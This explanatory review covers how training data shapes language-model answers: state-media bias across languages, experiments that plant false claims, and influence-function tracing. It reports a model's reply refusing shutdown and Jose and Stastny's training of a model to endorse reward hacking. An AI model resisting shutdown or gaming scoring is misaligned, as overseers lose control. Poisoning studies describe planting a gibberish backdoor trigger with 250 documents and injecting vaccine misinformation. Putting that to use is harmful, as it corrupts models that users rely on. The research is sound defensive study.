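A model's answers depend more on text in the language of the question, so commercial models trained on Chinese state media should be more favourable to China's government in Chinese than in English. In November 2023, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 questions in both languages, such as whether Xi Jinping is an autocrat. They translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare each pair in one language without knowing which answer came from the Chinese question. The assistants rated the answer to the Chinese question as more favourable 75.3 percent of the time for questions about China and 52.8 percent of the time, close to chance, for other questions.

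The researchers then used language models as judges to cover more systems. The answer to the Chinese-language question was more favourable in 72.6 percent of comparisons for GPT-3.5 and 84.0 percent for GPT-4o. Among Anthropic's models, the figures were 68.8 percent for Claude Sonnet and 88.2 percent for the larger Claude Opus. Several models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but the results for Britain and the United States showed no clear pattern.

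The researchers had written these questions themselves, so they repeated the test with 822 Chinese messages that real people had sent to ChatGPT and 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All of them mentioned Xi or the Communist Party. Every model again gave more favourable answers in Chinese.

R1, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, was more favourable to China than GPT-4o on 99 percent of the questions, in both languages. China regulates DeepSeek directly, so the model's post-training could explain this even if web data had no effect. That explanation is much less plausible for American developers, so the study concentrates on their models.

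### Thirty-seven countries and a replication

The last study covered 37 countries, such as Vietnam, Hungary and Sweden, that are each home to at least 70 percent of the world's speakers of their national language. Much of the text in such a language about the country's politics is likely to come from that country's media. The researchers asked four models about 134 questions per country, in English and in the national language, and compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index, an annual ranking by Reporters Without Borders.

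The less free a country's press, the more favourable the models' answers about it were in its own language compared with English. For countries with the freest press, answers in the two languages were similar, or slightly less favourable in the national language. The pattern generally disappeared when the researchers used the same languages to ask about the United States or China, so it doesn't seem to come from models writing more warmly about everything in some languages. The pattern was weaker for questions about named leaders, especially with Claude, which tends to avoid judging politicians.

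The team's companion website, *Cross-National Audit*, repeats the comparison with nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, though these too are behind the leading models of December 2026. Across 38 countries, apparently the original 37 plus China, the team reports a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favourable answers in the national language. All the newer models were still more favourable to Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. They also completed state-coordinated phrases much more often than the older models had.

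Unlike the original, the replication leaves out every question that a model refused in either language. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6 percent of the questions and GPT-5.5 refused 2.5 percent, so the models' scores don't cover the same questions. As with the national IQ figures, a high correlation doesn't show how large the differences are. This correlation is probably high partly because each country's score averages many judgements.

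### Other explanations for the language gap

People writing in Chinese may think better of China than people writing in English do, even if China had no Publicity Department. Waight and colleagues describe separating this difference from state influence as their main task, and only the Llama experiment does so directly. The 37-country comparison also helps. If ordinary patriotism were the cause, models should also answer favourably about Denmark in Danish and Sweden in Swedish, and they mostly don't.

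But the researchers accept that competing news outlets in free countries may publish more negative stories because readers want them, which would make models' answers in those countries' languages less favourable even if propaganda elsewhere had no effect. Countries with a free press also tend to be richer and to have more text online per person. The researchers found similar results with five other measures of media freedom, but they didn't hold wealth or the amount of text constant.

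Post-training may also matter. When the researchers translated Llama's instruction examples into Chinese, keeping the content the same, the scripted news had less effect. If commercial developers do most of their post-training in English, some of the gap between languages could come from less post-training in Chinese rather than a larger share of state text. By the same reasoning, a developer could close the gap with more fine-tuning while leaving the state text in the corpus.

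The researchers argue that state control of the media explains the six results together better than any alternative. That seems right for China, where they found the text in an open corpus and showed that it can change a model. For the other 37 countries, they have only a correlation. Nobody has traced a commercial model's answer to particular state articles, and doing so with influence functions would require access to the model's weights and training data.

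### Publishers' opt-outs and the mix of state media

State media also include public broadcasters with editorial independence, such as the BBC. In October 2026, Li, Haider and colleagues released WorldStateMedia, a dataset of 118 million pages from state-controlled and independent outlets, in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*. They extracted the pages from FineWeb, a family of open training corpora built from Common Crawl, and used the State Media Monitor database to label each outlet as controlled or independent.

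In English crawls, the share of state-media pages that came from controlled outlets rose from 39 percent in 2013 to 93 percent in 2025. The first of two jumps came in 2016, when the number of pages from controlled outlets more than doubled while the number from independent outlets held steady. The second began in late 2024, when the number from independent outlets fell several-fold while the number from controlled outlets changed far less. Li and colleagues attribute the second jump to publishers opting out of web crawling.

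The 93 percent is easy to misread, because all state media together stayed below 1 percent of English pages. Multiplying the two sets of figures gives each group's approximate share of the whole crawl:

| Share of English pages | 2013 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All state media | 0.36% | 0.19% |
| Controlled outlets | 0.14% | 0.18% |
| Independent outlets | 0.22% | 0.01% |

State-controlled outlets make up only slightly more of the crawl than in 2013, and about half as much as in early 2017, when state media peaked at 0.6 percent. The independent broadcasters have almost disappeared from it. Publishers that block crawlers to protect their work also remove their reporting from future corpora, while outlets that want to spread a government's views have little reason to block them. The older crawls still exist, so a developer who trains on all of them gets a more even mix than the 2025 figure suggests.

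Part of the rise also depends on the choice of labels. Li and colleagues applied the 2025 labels to every year, and in 2025 the database reclassified the U.S. Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America, from independent to controlled. With the 2022 labels, the controlled share still rises, from 33 to 82 percent. "Controlled" covers a wide range of outlets, including Al Jazeera and public media in Singapore and South Africa, and the label does not indicate whether their reporting is accurate.

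State media make up much more of the text in some smaller languages. In Uyghur, a language spoken mainly in western China, 17.8 percent of all pages came from state media, and controlled outlets supplied 58.5 percent of those, or about a tenth of all Uyghur pages. The figure combines the outlets of every government, so it doesn't show how much came from the Chinese government, and some of it could be from Radio Free Asia, which belongs to the reclassified American agency. In Māori, 6.8 percent of pages came from state media, all of them from independent broadcasters, so a high share of state media isn't necessarily a sign of propaganda.

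Li and colleagues found that only 0.2 percent of the Chinese pages in their corpus came from state outlets' own sites. Waight and colleagues looked for copied wording on any site and found that 1.64 percent of Chinese CulturaX matched state-coordinated text. Only 12 percent of those matches came from known government or news sites, so about 0.2 percent of the corpus both matched and came from such a site. The corpora and lists of sites differ, so the close agreement is partly luck, but counting by site clearly misses most copied text. The English figures probably understate the amount of copied text too.

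### State media as search results

State media can also affect a model's answers when its articles are retrieved as context. Li and colleagues tested this by giving four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, articles from WorldStateMedia and asking which country each of 251 disputed territories belonged to. They used 720 questions, written in the languages of the countries involved.

State-media articles reduced the models' agreement with Wikipedia in 8 of 16 comparisons, made little difference in 6 and increased it in 2. Wikipedia articles increased agreement in 7 of 8 comparisons, but they had a built-in advantage because Wikipedia was also the standard of accuracy. Agreement with Wikipedia also can't establish who owns a disputed island.

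A model's answers varied more between languages when it received only articles from the country whose language the question was in than when it received articles from all the claimants. They varied most when the single country's articles were the English versions that governments publish for foreign readers. However, giving the models every claimant's articles lowered their agreement with Wikipedia further. The four models tested are now old, and the researchers leave newer ones to later work.

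One side may also publish far more than the other. For a case study of Russia and Ukraine, Li and colleagues drew on 215,984 English articles from Russian-controlled outlets and only 4,066 from Ukrainian ones. The Russian articles said that Crimea "rejoined" Russia, while the Ukrainian ones said that Russia annexed it. A search that ranked pages only by relevance to a question about Crimea could easily return nothing but the Russian version.

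### From favourable tone to numbers

Almost all of this evidence is about tone, and it's hard to infer errors in estimates from tone. The audits record which of two answers is more favourable, not by how much. If every Chinese answer were slightly more favourable than its English counterpart, the result would be 100 percent. A model could also praise a government's economic management in Chinese and still give the same growth rate in both languages.

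Loaiza (2025) comes closer to measuring estimates by comparing six models' ratings of press freedom with a human benchmark. The models generally underrated press freedom, but five of the six rated their home countries more favourably than that tendency would predict, by as much as 260 percent. Favourable bias can therefore affect numerical estimates, at least when those estimates are judgements. The models also underestimated press freedom most where it is strongest. State media might contribute to this, but so might a general tendency to rate countries too similarly, as other models did for life satisfaction.

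In their only test of factual numbers, Waight and colleagues collected 1,128 official recommendations from 59 countries for the age at which children should receive a particular vaccine dose, then asked three models for that age in each country's main language. A health ministry's vaccine schedule resembles scripted news in some ways, since one institution writes it and many pages repeat it in the same form.

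The most common answer in every language was the American age. For doses where a country's schedule differs from the American one, Claude Opus gave the American age 50.8 percent of the time and GPT-4 68.8 percent. The national language still had an effect. For these doses, the researchers estimate that GPT-4o would give the country's own age 8 percent of the time if 60 percent of the language's speakers lived there, and 16.8 percent if 98 percent did. A government's text can therefore influence a number in its own language, but here the models usually gave the figure that was more common worldwide. Because the questions didn't name a country, an American answer to a question in Korean was unhelpful but not strictly false.

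Official statistics may differ from vaccine schedules because international organisations and foreign newspapers often republish them. Suppose a government reports unemployment of 4 percent and independent economists estimate 7, 8 or 9. In the national language, 95 of 100 pages give the official figure. In English, 55 of 100 do, and each of the economists' three estimates appears on 15. A model that gives the most common figure will answer 4 percent in both languages. Comparing the two answers would reveal no bias, even though both came from the government's figure.

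A test for numbers would therefore have to compare a model's answers with the official and independent figures, as well as with each other. Good candidates are quantities for which the two sets of figures differ widely, such as deaths in an epidemic or the size of a protest. As in the test proposed for national IQ figures, the researcher would query the model offline and look for distinctive numbers, but would do so in both languages. No such test appears to have been published.

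## Experiments that plant false claims in training text

Researchers who study commercial models cannot see what those models were trained on. Several teams have avoided this problem by writing false text themselves, then training one model with it and another without it. The planted claims range from a wrong oven temperature to medical misinformation.

### Documents that call their own claim false

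*Negation Neglect* (Mayne and colleagues, May 2026) tests whether a model learns a false claim from documents that present the claim and warn that it is false. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a 397-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, on such documents and then measured its belief rate, the share of test questions that a model answers as if the claim were true.

| Documents used in fine-tuning | Belief rate |
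|---|---|
| None | 2.5% |
| The claim without warnings | 92.4% |
| The claim with warnings that it is false | 88.6% |
| The claim with specific corrections | 39.9% |

The warnings made almost no difference. Specific corrections helped much more, but they still left the belief rate 37 points higher than before the fine-tuning.

The model could interpret the warnings. When the researchers put the same documents in its prompt, it identified the claim as false. Training on the documents probably had a different effect because it makes the words that state the claim more likely, and learning to produce the warnings as well need not undo that.

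Denials largely worked when they were worded inside the claim itself. In the invented example of a country's disputed score, that means writing "The score is not 62" instead of "The score is 62. That figure is false". The first wording never contains the words "the score is 62", so training on it doesn't make them more likely in the same way. This is compatible with the "Copperton" experiment by Zhang, Li and Wu, because their training text contained no denials.

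Most debunkings of a disputed statistic probably resemble the version that failed. A critic of the national IQ figures, for example, usually has to quote a figure before explaining what is wrong with its sample. In the hundred-page example about one score, *Negation Neglect* suggests that pages that state the number and then object to it count almost as ordinary mentions, so the probability of 62 would be closer to 85 percent than to 80. Critics could try to avoid this by putting the denial in the same clause as the number or leaving the number out.

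But the small gap between 92.4 and 88.6 percent may understate the effect of warnings, because belief rates level off once a model has trained on enough documents. If 10,000 documents produce a belief rate of 92 percent and 5,000 produce 89 percent, warnings that halve the effect of each document would lower the rate by only 3 points. On the web, where critics' pages may number in the dozens, the same warnings could reduce belief more.

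The result for documents in the prompt also means that a debunking page may do more good as a search result than as training text. Similarly, Thelwall's models responded to a retraction label when it was in the prompt.

### From fine-tuning to pretraining

Mayne and colleagues trained a finished model on a concentrated set of documents, whereas in pretraining, debunkings are scattered among billions of other pages and post-training comes afterwards. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues, 2026) shows that this difference can affect the results.

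In synthetic document fine-tuning, researchers have a language model write thousands of articles, reports and other documents that treat a claim as true, and then train another model on them. When researchers did this to the finished version of Qwen3-14B, using documents about the behaviour of AI systems, it also began to treat unrelated fictional things as real. They measured this by comparing the probabilities of the endings "real" and "fictional" for prompts such as "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional? It is". The original model gave Harry Potter a 1 percent chance of being real, and the fine-tuned models gave him 55 percent. For Tyrell Corporation, a company in the film *Blade Runner*, the probability rose from 3 to 53 percent.

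Nutter and colleagues call this reality drift. It is a problem for any experiment that plants a claim in an already trained model, because a high belief rate could partly reflect the model's general tendency to call things real.

To reduce the drift, the researchers trained the pretrained version of the model on the documents, recorded how its weights changed, and added those changes to the finished version. With this method, which they call grafting, the model gave Harry Potter a 25 percent chance of being real and Tyrell Corporation an 18 percent chance. Grafting approximates the slower method of adding the documents before post-training. When the researchers trained one model the slower way, the grafted model resembled it more closely on several tests than the ordinary fine-tuned model did.

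Grafting was also applied to five of the false claims from *Negation Neglect*. The grafted model scored 82 out of 100 for belief in the claims, against 93 for ordinary fine-tuning, and avoided 73 percent of the drift on made-up entities. General credulity therefore explains only a small part of why models accept planted claims. This experiment does not show whether warnings would work better in pretraining. A direct test would mix the documents with their warnings into a pretraining corpus at a realistic rate, then apply the usual post-training.

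More pretraining may not solve the problem by itself. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) tested models at different points in pretraining on surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury is longer than its year, and on common misconceptions. The prompt first gave examples that were obviously true or false, so a model could continue the pattern by judging either what is true or what sounds true. Models switched back and forth between the two during pretraining instead of steadily improving.

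### Random errors and consistent errors

Krestnikov trained his models from scratch, so his finding that correct solutions had an advantage only over random errors doesn't depend on fine-tuning. His measure of that advantage is

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(false)),

where P is the probability that the model gives to a solution, and the sum covers every wrong solution that the program generating the errors could have written for that problem. A model that only matched the frequencies in the corpus, where each problem had one correct and one wrong solution, would score 50 percent.

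Suppose a model is asked for 12 × 7 and assigns a probability of 0.45 to 84, 0.20 to 82, 0.15 to 94 and 0.10 to 74. The correct answer's share is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.45), or 50 percent, so the model has no overall preference for it. But someone who compared 84 only with 82 would get 0.45 / 0.65, or 69 percent, and might conclude that the model favours the correct answer. The apparent preference arises because this comparison leaves out the probability of the other two wrong answers.

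At 86 million parameters, the share was 59 percent against all possible random errors and 77.6 percent against only the error that appeared in the corpus. Krestnikov found no preference for correct solutions in smaller models on the main corpus, although small models also assign probability to answers that never occurred, which lowers their scores. In models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, the share was 54.5 to 56.8 percent against random errors and 49.3 to 50.7 percent against a consistent false rule.

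Divided errors still affect what a user sees. A program that picks the most likely answer would output 84 in the example, even though the model has no overall preference for it. When Krestnikov had the 86-million-parameter models write out solutions this way, they solved 52.8 percent of problems after training with random errors and 35.5 percent after training with consistent errors.

When a statistic is disputed, this effect can work against the better figures, as in the hundred-page example, because people who copy a table all repeat the same number, while independent researchers rarely arrive at exactly the same one.

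The frequency of errors in training text has more influence when the errors are consistent. When four-fifths of the solutions followed one false rule, the model preferred the false solution in 90 percent of pairs. In a separate corpus with four random errors for every correct solution, an 86-million-parameter model still preferred the correct one in about 76 percent of pairs.

### Two failed explanations and an exception

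Krestnikov originally expected compression to explain why a single false rule has an advantage over random errors. Predicting text well is mathematically equivalent to compressing it, and a model can store one false rule in little space but has to memorise each of thousands of unrelated errors. If this were the cause, the model should shift more probability from the errors to the correct answers when the set of errors is more complicated.

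In one test, he increased the number of false rules from one to ten and chose among them at random for each problem. With one rule, the model preferred the correct solution in 47 percent of pairs. With ten, it did so in 90 percent, but this rise came from dividing the errors among more rules. The correct share, which counts all the wrong solutions, fell from 47.9 to 38.7 percent.

Krestnikov then used one false rule that added a number to the result of a multiplication, and varied how many different numbers the rule had to store. As the count rose from 1 to 64, the correct solution's share against the one error in the corpus rose from 55.6 to 71.8 percent, but its share against all the errors the rule could have produced fell from 55.6 to 51.3 percent. He withdrew the claim that either test supports compression.

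A third experiment suggests that predictability matters more than complexity. Krestnikov kept the set of possible errors the same and changed the rule for choosing among them. At 474 million parameters, the correct share was 43.4 percent when the choice depended on a digit visible to the model and 54.9 percent when the choice was random. The correct solution was still more likely than the particular error in the corpus, so the model had not simply adopted the false system. It may also have become less confident about the arithmetic.

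The simplest version of the rule with stored numbers, which always added the same amount, is the exception to the main finding. Although this version is perfectly consistent, the correct solutions held a 55.6 percent share against it. The rule changed only the first multiplication and left the rest of the solution correct, but Krestnikov has no tested explanation for why that would matter.

### Whether a biased table is a consistent error

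A consistently biased compilation of country scores resembles Krestnikov's false rules in some ways. Every copy has the same number for each country, and a model can predict some entries from others. Lynn and Vanhanen's imputed figures are mostly averages of neighbouring countries' scores, so a model that had learned the measured figures could in principle learn the rule that produces the imputed ones.

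The correct answers did, however, have a small advantage over a rule that always subtracts the same amount, which is the closest match to a table in which every score is 12 points too low. It would be a mistake to expect the same advantage for country scores, because correct arithmetic answers also follow a rule, and a model can learn it from thousands of other problems. Nobody can calculate a country's average test score from a general rule, so the sound figures have no such support.

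Another of Krestnikov's experiments more closely resembles training on a table of facts. He changed the names in Wikipedia paragraphs by one fixed scheme, replacing every "France" with "Japan" and every "Paris" with "Tokyo", and trained models on equal amounts of original and altered text. The models preferred the original paragraph in only 45.9 to 48.7 percent of pairs. He did not fully control for length, but the results showed no sign that the models had filtered out the false version.

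A model could also use the rest of a page as a clue to whether a claim is true. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) argues that false statements tend to occur together, and tests this on news articles in which annotators had labelled each event. About 2.1 percent of the events were labelled "certain-false", but if one event in an article had that label, the chance that another did was about 4.3 percent. This evidence is indirect because such labels mark events that an article presents as not having happened, rather than errors in the article.

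If the clue exists, it would help more with some bad sources than with others. The bixonimania preprints were full of absurd statements, so a model could learn to connect the disease with jokes. But a site that ranks countries by IQ may also list their correct capitals, populations and currencies, and nothing else on the page would distinguish the disputed IQ column from the accurate ones.

Krestnikov's experiments therefore give no reason to expect pretraining to filter out a biased compilation. If the compilation's figures are also the most common ones online, the experiments suggest that the model would favour them. But his models were tiny by commercial standards, and he makes no claims about production systems.

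### How much false text is enough

Medical misinformation can affect a model even when it makes up a tiny share of the corpus. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) added false medical articles to The Pile, a widely used open training corpus, and trained models from scratch. In *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation*, Tangermann quotes their finding that replacing one million of 100 billion tokens with vaccine misinformation (about 2,000 articles) increased harmful content in the model's output by 4.8 percent.

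Tangermann's headline claim that "the whole thing becomes compromised" overstates a rise of that size. In a summary of the study, the physician Babatunde Carew gives its p-value as 0.038, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 4 percent of the time. He also notes that the team tested only one training corpus. The models were small, with 1.3 billion or 4 billion parameters, according to the paper's supplement.

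*It's remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs* reports that larger doses had wider effects. When false articles made up 0.5 or 1 percent of the training text, models also gave more harmful answers on medical topics the articles had not covered. Reality drift is a similar spillover, but these models had trained on the false text from the start, so spillover does not come only from fine-tuning a finished model. Alber and colleagues also found that the affected models did as well as clean ones on standard medical benchmarks, so a developer who relied on those tests would have missed the problem.

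Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of planted documents can matter more than their share of the corpus. They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, giving the larger ones proportionally more text, and planted documents meant to teach the models to produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. At every size, 250 documents were enough, but 100 were not. The extra clean text might have diluted the effect in larger models, but these models also tend to need fewer examples to learn something.

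| Experiment | False text | Share of training text | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, 600 million parameters | 250 documents | 0.0035% | Gibberish after a set phrase |
| Souly and colleagues, 13 billion parameters | 250 documents | 0.00016% | The same |
| Alber and colleagues | About 2,000 articles | 0.001% | 4.8 percent more harmful content |

The two studies seem to disagree about larger models. Alber and colleagues kept the percentage fixed and estimated that a model trained on 2 trillion tokens would need 40,000 false articles for a similar effect. If the effect depended on the number of documents instead, 2,000 would still be enough.

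Both studies can be right, because they planted different kinds of text. The phrase that Souly and colleagues used did not occur in the clean text, so adding more clean text does not counteract the planted documents. By contrast, there are many reliable documents about vaccines, and a larger corpus contains more of them.

Suppose a corpus has 500 pages with a false figure for a real disease and 500 with the correct one. A model that matches frequencies gives the false figure a probability of 50 percent. If the corpus grows tenfold and the extra text includes 4,500 more correct pages but no more false ones, the probability falls to 500 / 5,500, or about 9 percent. Getting it back to 50 percent would take 5,000 false pages in total. For an invented disease, no correct pages compete with the planted figure, so it keeps its full probability at either corpus size if there are enough pages for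 the model to learn it.

The useful percentage for a false claim about a real subject is therefore its share of the text on that subject. Waight and colleagues found that state-coordinated text was far more common among Chinese documents about political leaders and institutions than in the corpus as a whole. Similarly, a disputed figure for a small country could be a negligible part of the web and still appear on most of the pages that give any figure.

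These counts are not thresholds for facts in general, because Souly and colleagues taught models a behaviour, which weakened slowly when they continued training on clean text. But if a model needs anything like 250 documents to learn about an invented disease, the handful of pages about bixonimania online in spring 2024 were far too few.

### How firmly a model holds a planted claim

A model might repeat a planted claim when asked about it directly but not use it in other contexts. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested for this by planting 24 false claims, one at a time, in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. For each claim, they fine-tuned the model on 40,000 synthetic documents mixed with as many ordinary web pages. One claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

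The researchers then gave the model tasks in which the claim mattered but the prompt did not mention it, such as writing software for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. The model usually used the false temperature. A planted claim about gravity changed its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. A false statistic in a training corpus could therefore distort estimates of other quantities that depend on it, and people who searched those answers for the statistic itself would not find it.

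Most of the planted claims also persisted when the researchers told the model that its training had included something false and asked it to reason from first principles, or had a second model argue against the claim over several turns. Longer reasoning didn't help much either. In one case, Qwen3-32B's reasoning identified 350°F as common advice but still ended at 450°F.

Plausible false claims withstood testing best. When Slocum and colleagues planted false claims about recent events in a smaller model, linear probes on the model's activations often could not distinguish them from true statements. Claims that contradicted basic knowledge were less robust. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. A wrong prevalence or test score is usually much more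 plausible than a wrong law of gravity, so it is likely to withstand such tests.

Models typically began to treat a claim as true after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents of about 500 tokens each. Training on paraphrases of one text was enough for a model to answer direct questions about the claim, but training on many different kinds of document made it apply the claim in other contexts much more reliably. A disputed statistic that appears in journal articles, country rankings, blogs and forum arguments naturally has this variety.

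The apparent credibility of the sources made little difference. Slocum and colleagues rewrote the documents to attribute the claim to well-known institutions, invented ones or nobody, and the model accepted it about equally in each case. It mattered much more that the documents agreed with each other and stated the claim clearly. If pretraining works the same way, other pages that accurately repeat a retracted paper's figure make a model much more likely to accept it, and the journal's reputation has little effect.

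Passing such tests doesn't mean a planted claim has replaced what the model learned before. For *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents about reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. The documents presented it as acceptable because it helps developers find those flaws. The model then defended this view in answers to direct questions, in related tasks and in debates.

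The researchers next trained the model on coding problems that rewarded cheating. Models that learn to cheat often start to misbehave in unrelated situations, apparently because they associate cheating with bad behaviour in general. A training prompt that called cheating acceptable prevented this wider misbehaviour, but the documents did not. Models trained on the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misaligned behaviour, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that learned to cheat without them.

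In another run, Jose and Stastny used documents to link reward hacking with particular ethical views that the model had not connected with it before. This time the documents did affect later training, and the models that learned to cheat adopted those views. Planted text seems to add a new association more reliably than it overrides an old one.

Their experiment concerned an attitude, and the result may not apply to numbers. If it does, a model trained on a false figure for a familiar quantity could also retain the correct one, and the wording of a question might determine which the model gives. A researcher could test for this by asking for the quantity directly, then for something calculated from it, and checking whether the two answers imply the same figure.

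## Tracing an answer to training documents with influence functions

Unlike researchers who plant a false claim and know which documents contain it, someone who finds a wrong figure in an existing model's answer has to work backwards to its source. Comparing generations of models, as with "vegetative electron microscopy", can show when an error first appeared but not which document it came from. The most direct test is to delete a suspect document, retrain the model from scratch and see whether the answer changes. Testing every document in a billion-document corpus this way would take a billion training runs. Influence functions estimate the outcome of each run from the finished model, without retraining.

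### The formula in a ten-page example

Suppose the quantity of interest, f, is the probability that a model gives to "62" as a country's score. Removing a document z from a corpus of n documents changes f by approximately

(1/n) × ∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z).

The query gradient, ∇f, contains one number for each of the model's weights, the rate at which f rises as that weight increases. The document gradient, ∇L(z), contains the same rates for the loss on document z. Training lowers this loss, so removing the document would shift the weights in a direction that raises it. If that shift also lowers the probability of "62", the document supported the answer.

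H is the Hessian, a table of how sharply the average loss over the whole corpus curves as the weights change. In directions where the loss curves sharply, the other documents constrain the weights, so removing one document moves them very little. The same document gradient moves the weights much further in flat directions. Multiplying the gradient by the inverse, H⁻¹, accounts for this difference.

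A toy model has a single weight, w, and a training corpus of ten pages. Six pages give the score as 62 and four give it as 80. The model gives 62 the probability p = 1 / (1 + e^(−w)), and training ends at w = 0.405, where p = 0.6.

| Part of the formula | Value at p = 0.6 |
|---|---|
| Query gradient | p(1 − p) = 0.24 |
| Hessian | p(1 − p) = 0.24, so its inverse is 1 / 0.24 |
| Document gradient, page with 62 | −(1 − p) = −0.4 |
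| Document gradient, page with 80 | p = 0.6 |

For a page with 62, the estimated change is (1/10) × 0.24 × (1 / 0.24) × (−0.4) = −0.04, so the probability should fall from 60 to 56 percent. Retraining on the other nine pages, five of which give 62, would produce 5/9, or 55.6 percent. For a page with 80, the estimate is 66 percent and retraining would produce 66.7. The estimates are slightly off because the formula is a linear approximation around the current weights, while the true relationship is curved.

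### From one weight to billions

A model with 8 billion weights has a Hessian with 8 billion rows and 8 billion columns, which is too large for any computer to store or invert. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) approximated it using EK-FAC. They treated each layer as independent of the others and replaced its part of the Hessian with two smaller tables, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this replaces a trillion entries with two million. Finally, they measured how much the gradients actually vary in each direction and corrected the combined table to match.

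The second obstacle is the number of documents, since each one needs its own gradient. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) introduced TrackStar, which compresses every gradient to 65,536 numbers and saves it for reuse with later questions. TrackStar also reduces the weight of whatever the test questions have in common, such as their wording, and scales all gradients to the same length so that long documents don't dominate the results. The score is the cosine of the angle between the document's compressed gradient and the question's. It ranks documents but no longer estimates how many points the answer would change by.

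Real networks also break the formula's assumption that training ended at a single lowest point of the loss. Developers usually stop earlier, and a large network has many settings of its weights that fit the text equally well, so the Hessian may have no usable inverse. The standard remedy, damping, adds a small constant to the curvature in every direction.

This changes what the formula estimates. According to Grosse and colleagues, the result approximates the effect of adjusting the finished model to fit one document slightly better or worse, while keeping the model's weights and other predictions close to where they were, rather than the effect of retraining without the document. They expect the method to miss large reorganisations during training, so a document that mattered early on could receive a low score.

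Even an exact calculation would be hard to interpret because, as Sindlinger and colleagues note, the effect of leaving out one document is very sensitive to the randomness of training. If two runs on identical text differ by a percentage point in the probability of "62", a single page's contribution will usually be too small to detect.

### Early results from a 52-billion-parameter model

Before 2023, researchers had applied influence functions to models with at most 300 million parameters, the largest of which were image models. Grosse and colleagues applied them to models with up to 52 billion. They found that influence was spread over many training passages, so the typical answers they studied did not come from memorising a handful of documents.

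Larger models also drew on passages with less obvious similarities to the answer being traced. When the researchers traced a chatbot's reply that it did not want to be shut down, the most influential passages for an 810-million-parameter model only shared words with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing". For the largest model, the top passage came from a story in which a spaceship's computer pleads with its crew to stay.

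A passage had a significant influence only if the phrases related to the question came before those related to the answer. If this holds for statistics, a page that reads "the average IQ in Sierra Leone is 45.07" would affect a model's answer about the country's average IQ much more than one that reads "45.07 is the average IQ in Sierra Leone". Ranking tables would also tend to have more influence, because they normally print the country first.

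These results are now mainly of historical interest. The researchers searched only a fraction of the pretraining corpus, considered only one type of layer and left out post-training.

### Influence and factual support

People who ask where a model got a figure may be looking for the pages that state it or for the pages that made the model more likely to produce it. In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) call the first search corroborative attribution and the second contributive attribution. TrackStar's results suggest that the two searches often lead to different pages.

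Chang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on C4, a corpus of 160 billion tokens in 365 million passages made from Common Crawl. They searched the whole corpus for the passages behind 5,415 facts, such as the country where a college is located. The compressed gradients took up 87 terabytes. For comparison, they ran BM25, a standard keyword method that ranks passages by the words they share with the query, giving rare words more weight.

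The study measured each retrieved passage's influence by training the finished model for one more step on that passage and recording how much the probability of the correct answer rose. A separate language model judged whether each passage stated the fact.

| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83% |
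| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11% |

The keyword search was much better at finding passages that stated the fact, but TrackStar's passages raised the model's probability of the correct answer more than twice as much. TrackStar's choices also had a larger effect in a smaller test on Wikipedia sentences, raising the probability by 0.90 percent, compared with 0.52 percent for sentences known to state the fact.

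The extra training step imperfectly measures how much a passage contributed during the original training. The model had already trained on all of C4 twice, and further training on a passage it has learned thoroughly changes it little. The test may therefore underrate the influence of the plainest statements of a fact.

Still, a page can support an answer that it doesn't contain. Asked where a man named Alemayehu Shumye died, the model correctly answered Addis Ababa, but the top passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. The model had probably associated the name with Ethiopia. For a question about a Dutch writer's native language, the top passage said he was born in Amsterdam. Another influential page for a language question just repeated that "this entry is only available in English" and other languages.

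Wrong answers come from the same mixture of sources. Chang and colleagues traced 1,592 wrong answers and found passages supporting 28.5 percent of them. Many of these answers were not really wrong. For example, the model called Ricky Gervais an actor when the expected answer was comedian. Most of the passages behind the other errors matched only part of the question or answer, which suggests the model was guessing from partial information.

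This difference could help show how a model arrived at a disputed statistic. If the most influential pages print the exact figure, the model probably learned it from them, but if they only describe poverty or schooling in the country, the model may have estimated it. This test is less reliable for facts that appear often in the corpus. TrackStar returned fewer supporting passages for facts whose two names appeared together in at least 10,000 documents, possibly because the model had learned these facts early and their gradients had since shrunk. The gradient also shrinks in the toy model, where its value for a page with 62 is −(1 − p), which approaches zero as p approaches 1.

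As models became larger and trained for longer, the documents that influenced an answer overlapped more with the documents that stated the fact. A current commercial model may therefore rely more on such documents than this one did, although nobody outside the companies can check this.

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) found a similar gap using EK-FAC in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They ranked 5 million pretraining documents for two models from the company Cohere. The top 500 documents contained the answer to 55 percent of factual questions for the 7-billion-parameter model and 30 percent for the 35-billion-parameter model.

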